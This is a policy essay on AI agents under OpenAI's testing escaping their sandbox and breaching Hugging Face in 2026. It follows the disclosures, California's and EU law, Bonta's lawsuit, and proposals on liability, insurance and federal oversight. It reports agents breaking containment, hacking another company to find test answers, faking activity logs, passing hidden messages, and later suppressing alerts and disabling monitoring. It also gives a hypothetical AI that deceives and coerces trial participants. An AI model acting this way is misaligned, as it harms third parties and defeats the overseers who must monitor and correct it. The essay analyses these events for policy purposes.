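In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far smaller than anything AI laws treat as catastrophic. But the incident exposed missing precautions at a leading developer, so it is an early test of the hope that minor incidents will help officials discover the neglect that causes major ones.

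### The break-in and the disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers and relied instead on a test environment isolated from the internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents escaped, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in to look for them. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company.

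According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using the internet without permission and that agents were leaving each other messages. When the agents' activity crashed an internal service in early July, the managers who dealt with the crash did not know how much these warning signs mattered. Staff repaired the service and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had found another way out, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face.

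Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI says that a security alert on July 19 led it to the agents, that it linked them to the intrusion the next day, and that it told the public on July 21. California's attorney general later gave a different account, in which OpenAI claimed to have learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face is a technology company, and a small hospital or town council might not have noticed at all.

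OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning and flag misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. They would probably have helped, since OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

At first OpenAI gave few details. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on July 23, and Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding more information. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

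On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report. The same day two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis, based on access OpenAI had given them. The technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that OpenAI was not required to disclose so much or to give outsiders access.

Three of the outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had responded, which a court would need to know to decide whether OpenAI was careless.

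### Why California's AI law did not apply

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Because nobody had been hurt, the hack could be reportable only under SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and KQED takes the exclusion to cover the July tests. This is debatable, because OpenAI designed the tests to measure hacking rather than deception, and METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. State officials could perhaps have argued that the clause applied, but they would still have had to show a material increase in catastrophic risk, and METR did not publish its findings until 16 days after the hearing.

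Other incidents also fell outside the law. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, and none of them triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law had then been in force for more than seven months, but without audits or inspections, the legislators who oversee it could not tell whether developers were obeying it.

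State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, grew more critical over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, but in September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

Wiener is probably right that the escape would have been reportable under SB 1047, since hundreds of agents able to break into another company's servers probably raised the risk of a critical harm enough. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the hack. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thinks mandatory audits and a duty to take further precautions could have helped prevent such losses of control. But an auditor who came once a year would have had to notice that OpenAI wasn't monitoring one group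 of internal tests. To fine the company afterwards, the state would have had to prove that a violation caused the damage to Hugging Face or posed an imminent threat.

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047. But on August 22 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to the commentator Goryachev, OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and better cybersecurity throughout development.

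Four days later OpenAI announced that it was introducing both in its own research, so by then the amendment would have burdened its competitors more than OpenAI. That doesn't make it a bad proposal, because a duty that binds every developer removes the advantage of skipping the precaution. But neither change would have lowered the reporting threshold that kept the July incident outside the law.

Two months later, California's legislators were still taking evidence, questioning AI executives about the technology at a committee hearing (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

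### The same incident under European rules

OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the EU AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be.

The Act's wording suggests two ways this could happen. First, the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. A model OpenAI had built only for internal research did most of the damage in July, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company did not describe as pre-release, also took part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the exemption applied. Developers will often test their most capable models before releasing them, so the exemption could exclude some of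 the most informative incidents.

Second, the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If staff stopped an escape before it did any damage, the developer might not have to report it, even if the escape revealed the same missing precautions. SB 53 has a similar weakness.

OpenAI's disclosure to the AI Office is also weak evidence that the threat of European fines makes developers report incidents. The Commission could not enforce the Act's duties on these models until August 2, twelve days after OpenAI had told the public. A harder test will be an incident that nobody outside the developer has noticed, because the developer could still keep it secret.

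### California's investigation and lawsuit

Other states acted before California. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI on August 3, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in early September. He already had unusual leverage over the company. In 2025 he had approved its restructuring after it signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

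California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law nationally, was investigating OpenAI and other developers at about the same time.

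California Attorney General Bonta sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws rather than on SB 53's penalty clause. One prohibits unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large, such as a factory polluting a river.

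Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. He also alleges that it broke its own policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

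These are allegations, and the case was six days old when Bonta defended it in his November 22 newsletter, which The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without the details the two sides dispute, since a loss of control could be anything from a brief unauthorised download to an attack.

Bonta calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". The drawbridge experiment showed how easily people make that judgement after the event, but Bonta can point to warnings that staff saw in May. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

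In a statement reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said it would keep working with Bonta's office, but objected that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures partly support the objection, but the objection doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its precautions.

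Other developers may now admit less about their own failures. OpenAI published more about its failure than it had to, and Bonta has built part of his case on what it admitted. Rice and colleagues found that companies that admitted weak accounting controls fared worse afterwards than companies that had kept quiet. But Bonta also complains about OpenAI's silence, and if a court punishes the company for resisting the subpoenas, developers will have a reason to be more open.

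Two of Bonta's allegations, that OpenAI misled the public and broke its own policies, resemble breaches of SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. He may have relied on older laws instead because SB 53 penalises a developer for departing from its published safety framework, and the internal policies in question may not have been part of it. The older laws also allow a court to order changes in how the company works, which may matter more to Bonta than fines.

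He seeks fines of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, they would owe $400,000 between them. A fine of that size would hardly matter to the firm in the earlier invented example, which saved $20 million a year by skipping its tests. But if the court instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a violation, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. With a range that wide, a developer can't work out in advance how much care the threat of a fine would justify.

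Court orders could matter more than fines. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every test of its most capable models, skipping the monitoring would be contempt of court even if no agent escaped. A lawsuit prompted by an incident would then allow enforcement before further harm, though only against OpenAI.

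### Whether OpenAI became more careful, and why

By its own account, OpenAI took expensive precautions. It paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning and in all evaluations where the model can use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the activity.

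Nobody outside the company seems to have checked how well these measures work, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess its response. According to Axios, researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This could mean that the new safeguards were weak, or that they revealed a problem the company would previously have missed.

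The first precautions came before California's formal enforcement, but deterrence could still explain them. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI announced in the third week of August that it would slow its development of models. That was before Alabama's subpoena and about two weeks before Bonta announced his investigation. But the 15 states had already made their demands, and a company in OpenAI's position would expect lawsuits long before anyone filed one. Deterrence is supposed to work through such expectations.

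OpenAI also had strong motives that did not come from officials. Its agents had gained administrator access to part of its own research network, so poor containment threatened the company. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike learning about a hack from the victim rather than from OpenAI. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. OpenAI cites the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model as a separate reason for stronger safeguards.

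Researchers can't separate these motives using one case. They would need to compare OpenAI with a developer that had a similar incident but faced much less legal pressure. Anthropic and Meta are poor comparisons because their disclosures came amid the same public alarm and their incidents may have differed in seriousness.

The months before the attack are better evidence about deterrence. SB 53 had been in force since January, and the laws on nuisance and unfair competition for much longer. OpenAI still ran hacking tests with its filters off and no monitors running, and resumed them after its agents had crashed an internal service. An accident alone does not prove that a firm took too little care. But OpenAI had already built the monitors and used them elsewhere, and extending them to these tests would presumably have cost less than holding back its largest training run. The prospect of later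 penalties was not enough to make OpenAI monitor the tests.

The response also focused mainly on the failings the attack had exposed: weak containment, missing monitoring, slow escalation of warnings and agents' willingness to cheat. The break-in gave neither the company nor the attorney general any particular reason to look for unrelated failings, such as missing pathogen tests.

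## Proposals to make the threat of later penalties reach catastrophes

A penalty that comes only after a catastrophe is a weak deterrent, because the firm could pay for only part of the harm and will probably never be made to pay anything. Some reformers would charge firms earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. Others would make insurers, competitors or the government share the cost, so that they have a reason to watch the firm. Several members of Congress want officials to check precautions before anything goes wrong.

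### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Some accidents do little damage but show that a system could have done far more. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts use punitive damages in such cases to make the firm pay for that larger danger as well as for the injuries it caused.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in all. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Split among the 100 participants, this gives each $20 million in punitive damages. A large developer could pay the $2 billion, but not $1 trillion.

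A charge equal to the expected harm is enough only if a smaller accident is certain to expose the danger. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If there is only a 1 in 10 chance that a smaller accident leads to an award first, the award has to be $10 billion for the firm to expect to pay $1 billion. The general formula is

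award = ph/w

where p is the chance of the catastrophe, h is the harm it would do, and w is the chance that a smaller accident leads to an award first.

| Chance that a smaller accident leads to an award first | Award needed | Could a firm with $50 billion pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $1 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 10 | $10 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 50 | $50 billion | Only with everything it owns |
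| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | No |

When warnings are rarer than 1 in 50, the firm again can't pay enough. Weil accepts that the proposal works badly if warnings are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to think they are. The likelihood of a warning probably depends on the danger. The July break-in at Hugging Face was close to the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but a missing pathogen test may produce no warning.

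A firm might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the danger of a large one. Suppose the firm with a 1 in 10 chance of a warning can spend $100 million on a patch that cuts that chance to 1 in 100 but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. If the court keeps the award at $10 billion, the firm's expected payment falls from $1 billion to $100 million. If the court notices the patch and raises the award to $100 billion, the firm can pay only half of it, and its expected payment still falls to $500 million. The patch is profitable in both cases, and officials lose a chance to learn about the danger.

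Courts could reduce this temptation by awarding the extra damages only when the best way to prevent the small accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. But courts would then have to decide which method was best, and even developers often disagree about that.

Estimating p is just as much of a problem. With a 1 in 10 chance of a warning, an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 would support an award of $100 billion, and one who puts it at 1 in 100,000 would support $100 million. Weil replies that any policy for reducing the danger depends on some estimate of it, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. An accident is evidence about the risk, but jurors in Viscusi's research made their largest errors about unlikely events with very large losses. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to vary so much that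 developers may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good precautions.

Existing law is another obstacle. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and victims could seldom prove either after an AI accident. Judges also worry that an award many times larger than the compensation would deny the defendant due process, and the award in the clinical trial example is 200 times larger. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but neither can override a constitutional limit on the size of awards.

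Weil would prefer legislators to act before the first case, because developers respond to the liability they expect. Weil also proposes strict liability, partly to encourage safety research. Under negligence, a developer has little legal reason to look for precautions that nobody else has adopted.

### Doubts about relying on courts

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks the law already relies too heavily on lawsuits. He doesn't want judges and juries without expertise to settle highly technical questions. He also expects lawyers to extend any rule meant for catastrophes to ordinary business, and cites research that casts doubt on whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful.

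The field evidence on whether liability makes firms more careful is mixed. Some firms did take more care because of it, but the clearest cases, toxic waste and bank failures, involved harms that were familiar and easy to trace.

Ball would let companies and their customers settle more of these questions by contract. That could work well for a business whose AI tool makes mistakes in its accounts, because the business can negotiate over who pays for them. But a contract can't help a hospital that has never dealt with the developer and loses its records to an escaped agent. If the law leaves the loss with the hospital, the developer has less reason to prevent similar losses.

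Ball accepts that contracts don't solve the problem of catastrophes, and has outlined a liability proposal that he considers not very different from SB 1047. His warning about lawyers stretching the rules applies most to Weil's punitive damages, because almost any AI failure could have been worse, so victims would often have a reason to argue that theirs was nearly a catastrophe.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

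An insurer that must pay for accidents has its own reason to find out which firms are careful. Governments already require some drivers, builders and carriers of hazardous waste to have liability insurance or a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) shows in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance can make people either more or less careful, depending on what the insurer can observe.

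Suppose someone with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. An insurer that can observe how careful the person is will reduce the premium by $500 for a precaution that cuts the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The same precaution would save an uninsured person only $100.

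If an insurer can't observe whether a customer takes a precaution, it can't offer a discount for it, and insurance weakens the customer's incentive to take it. Someone who might owe $100,000 but has $80,000 of coverage stands to lose only $20,000. Even someone whom an accident would bankrupt either way has slightly less reason to be careful, because paying the premium leaves them with less to lose.

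A minimum asset requirement avoids this problem because firms remain liable with their own money. But it shuts out some poorer firms whose products would be worth the risk, and it makes the remaining firms more careful only if their owners put in more money to qualify. Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care, and that either may be better when they can't. He sees much less need for either requirement when a firm endangers only its customers, who can consider the danger when deciding what to buy.

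The firm from the earlier worked example has $50 billion and could do $1 trillion of harm. Suppose, unrealistically, that an insurer could cover everything the firm can't pay. If the insurer could observe the firm's care, the firm would spend the efficient $265 million a year on care and pay a premium of about $48 million. If it couldn't, the firm would spend about $114 million on care, slightly less than it would without insurance, and the premium would be about $970 million.

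Insurance would help even in the second case. A product that earned $500 million a year would no longer look profitable, so the firm wouldn't sell it, and society would be better off. But any firm that stayed in the business would be no more careful than before.

### The nuclear precedent

Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that insurers could learn to judge how careful an AI developer is, as they did in the nuclear industry. Judging this from outside is much harder than pricing the risk of a leaking fuel tank, which Michigan's insurers could do largely from the tank's age and construction.

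Electric utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance, limited their liability and provided government money for larger losses. Insurers jointly formed American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and can charge more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings correlate with reports by government inspectors.

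According to Trout, a 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of its operation, 50 times the rate in the latest government-commissioned report. A 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. This is encouraging because serious nuclear accidents are rare and insurers had little experience of them.

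The industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Operators have reason to take its opinion seriously. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the government regulator, and the two top executives lost their jobs.

However, the government also licensed and inspected every plant, so nobody can tell how much of the safety record is due to insurance. Weil adds that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for an AI system of any given ability. The insurers also stood to lose only a limited amount. Adjusted for inflation, the most that American Nuclear Insurers will cover has hardly risen since 1957.

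Trout recommends making AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic losses up to a limit and requiring them to carry insurance. Victims could sue only the developer, which would reduce litigation and make the risk easier to insure. Weil objects to the limit because the public would bear the largest losses, which are the most important for developers to prevent. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect, and that raising the limit far above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful.

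Nobody has measured whether that is true. It isn't true in the worked example, where a firm with $200 billion at stake spends about $184 million on care and has a 1 in 4,000 chance of an accident each year, five times the efficient chance.

### When insurers would make AI developers more careful

In 2025 Trout, whose employer insures AI risks, examined when insurers reduce accidents rather than just pay for them. They tend to do this best when they specialise in one industry and have a few large customers, each of which could cost them a great deal. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, have an especially good record because members share the savings from safety research and can put pressure on careless members.

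A poorly designed law could have none of these advantages. If it required many AI companies to buy about $100 million of general cover, insurers would probably exclude catastrophes, spend little on studying each customer and wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, and this would do little or nothing to make them more careful.

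Trout instead recommends requiring only the few leading developers to buy insurance, with at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks. They could not buy it from their own subsidiaries. No single insurer is likely to offer that much, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint insurer if the developers refused. Insurers have suggested annual prices of 6 to 10 percent of the cover for smaller policies. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which a leading developer could afford.

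It is doubtful that anyone could set that price sensibly. Insurers have handled known dangers fairly well even when they could not measure them precisely, but they have done badly with dangers they had not considered. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout points out that governments were just as surprised. An insurer that can't set an exact price can still refuse to cover a developer that omits basic precautions, and even a crude price based on the scale of a business would discourage some dangerous activity.

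The insurer may also find it cheaper to win lawsuits than to prevent accidents. For instance, it could advise a developer to keep fewer records of its risks, which would make negligence harder to prove. Trout considers this the most serious way that relying on insurers can fail, and favours strict liability partly because it leaves less for lawyers to dispute.

An insurer that owes at most $2 billion also has no financial reason to care how much damage an accident does beyond that amount. It would lose $2 billion with or without the shutdown system from the earlier example, so it would gain nothing by requiring one. For a company like Alphabet, which could easily pay $2 billion itself, insurance adds no useful threat and helps only if the insurer judges the danger more soberly than the company does.

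### Making competitors pay

If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, Friedman would make the other frontier developers cover the rest. Riskier developers would pay more, under a formula based on measures such as computing power and revenue from AI. American states use a similar arrangement when an insurance company fails, requiring its competitors to contribute to a fund that pays its customers' claims.

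Suppose five developers have $50 billion each, and one of them could do $1 trillion of harm. If it alone is liable, it spends $115 million a year on care and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year. Sharing the liability doesn't change its calculation, because it still can't lose more than $50 billion. But the other four now stand to lose $200 billion between them, an expected loss of $200 million a year. If they could persuade it to spend $196 million a year, the chance would fall to 1 in 5,000 and their expected loss to $40 million. The extra care would cost $81 million a year and save the other four $160 million, so they would have good reason to insist on it, or even pay for it.

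That would still leave the chance of an accident at four times the efficient level, and it would work only if competitors could see what the developer is doing. Developers guard their methods closely and would have reason to suspect a rival who asked to inspect those methods. Friedman suggests that developers could agree on common safety practices and outside audits, with an exemption from competition law if necessary. They would also gain by sharing safety tools they might otherwise keep to themselves, because any accident could cost all of them money.

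A developer might become more reckless if it expected its competitors to pay. Friedman would therefore make it use up its own assets first, so that it loses as much as it would now. But Friedman also sees reasons to keep some bankrupt developers operating, such as those close to a breakthrough in safety or those whose staff and technology might go to a less careful buyer. If competitors had to step in earlier to save such a developer, it would have less to lose. To reduce this problem, Friedman would make the developer repay them over time.

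The contribution formula also uses measures that are easy to obtain, computing power and revenue, so a developer that monitors its agents properly would owe as much as an equally large one that doesn't. The money might be unavailable when victims need it, because an AI catastrophe could wipe out most of the value of every developer at once, and the government might then reduce their bills to save the industry.

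Friedman acknowledges that the arrangement depends on courts finding the first developer liable. If victims can't trace an attack or prove negligence, the other developers owe nothing and have little reason to watch their competitor.

### Charging for the risk in advance

The government could instead promise to cover catastrophic losses and charge each developer a fee for the risk. In Trout's version, every developer training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. For a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion. Unlike Weil's damages, developers would owe the fee whether or not a smaller accident happened, so the government would not need to divide the expected harm by the chance of such an accident.

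The government would estimate the chance of each kind of disaster by surveying experts, including the developers' own. Each expert would give an estimate and predict what the others would say. The government would pay more for answers that were more common than the experts had predicted. In theory, experts who expect most of the others to answer honestly earn the most by doing the same.

Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, since lower estimates mean lower fees. Trout would therefore recruit mostly independent experts and could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Some of the fees would fund safety research, and the government would add more money to projects that many developers supported.

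Even if experts answer a survey honestly, their estimates can be wrong because they may all lack the same information. Fees based on those estimates could also fail to reward care. Trout criticises the fees that nuclear plants paid for government protection because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. A fee based mainly on computing power would have the same fault. Developers would have a reason to train smaller models, but would save nothing by testing them better, unless the experts could see each developer's precautions and lower their estimates accordingly. Someone would then have to inspect developers before any harm occurred, much as a safety regulator does.

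### The federal bills of late 2026

Three proposals in Congress would create that kind of regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a new body in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

Of the three bills, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored in July, required independent audits and incident reports. It also set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Like the other two bills, the revised version would leave stronger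 state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Schiff's and Trahan's bills both rely on independent organisations to evaluate the models. If developers can choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluations could have the same weakness as audits of companies' accounting controls.

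The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, combines checks before harm with liability afterwards. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before developers use them internally and before release, and the models would have to meet government standards. Officials could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of its research. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

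With checks like these, a developer's chance of getting caught no longer depends on the chance of an accident. If a developer can't release a model without a required test, the penalty for skipping the test is a delay, which may cost a leading company far more than SB 53's $1 million fine. Evaluators inside OpenAI would also have had some chance of noticing that nobody was monitoring its hacking tests. An inspector who saw only finished models would have been too late, because the agents escaped during the tests.

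Critics of regulation doubt that officials would know what to require. Weil thinks regulators can make companies adopt established precautions but are poor at getting them to discover new ones, which matters in a field where the established ones are not enough. Some rules would be too strict, others too lax, and a few might make things worse. Friedman adds that a rule can become outdated before it takes effect. If it covers only models above a fixed size, for example, developers may soon find ways to build smaller ones that are just as dangerous.

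These are good reasons not to write detailed technical rules into a statute. They are weaker reasons not to put skilled evaluators inside the companies, because those evaluators could learn about new systems as developers build them. The alternative is to rely on developers to act on what they know and to share it. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups argued that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government rather than by companies.

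Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, says that the biggest AI companies are calling for regulation, and that placing independent monitors inside them is one of the most promising suggestions. A law would extend monitoring to companies that didn't volunteer. But the government would have to recruit monitors from a small group of people whom developers also want to hire, and each monitor would need access to valuable secrets.

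Delay is a more serious problem for the SAFE AI Act, and Hashim and colleagues call it the bill's biggest. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most of the other measures would start only 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Until then, officials could stop a model but would have few of the evaluations they could use to decide when to do so.

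### When nobody is left to sue or pay

After a disaster that killed everyone or destroyed the courts, nobody could claim damages. Minimum asset requirements and shared residual liability would therefore do nothing to deter a developer from risking such a disaster, because both rely on damages claims. Compulsory insurance is only slightly better. The developer pays its premium in advance, but an insurer has no financial reason to charge for a disaster after which it will receive no claims. The insurer's inspections might still help if the precautions that prevent smaller accidents also prevent catastrophes.

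The punitive damages Weil proposes can work even for this kind of disaster, because a court would award them after a smaller accident. They fail if no smaller accident happens first, or if the disaster happens before the lawsuit ends.

The advance fee doesn't require an accident. Trout notes that a government couldn't pay for human extinction either, so its promise to cover the loss would be worthless, but the developer would already have paid the fee. The amount is hard to set. At the earlier illustrative figure of $5 million per death, killing 8 billion people would count as $40 quadrillion of harm, so a training run with a one in a million chance of doing so would carry a fee of $40 billion. That would amount to a ban for most developers, and whether anyone could train a model would depend on small disagreements among experts about a tiny probability.

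Licences and inspections also apply before a disaster, and officials can refuse permission without putting a price on extinction. They still have to recognise the danger in time, and an American regulator has little power over a developer that trains and uses its models abroad. Liability has the same geographical limit. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's court judgments, but doubts it is practical. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees rivalry between governments over AI as a major obstacle to any international system of compensation.
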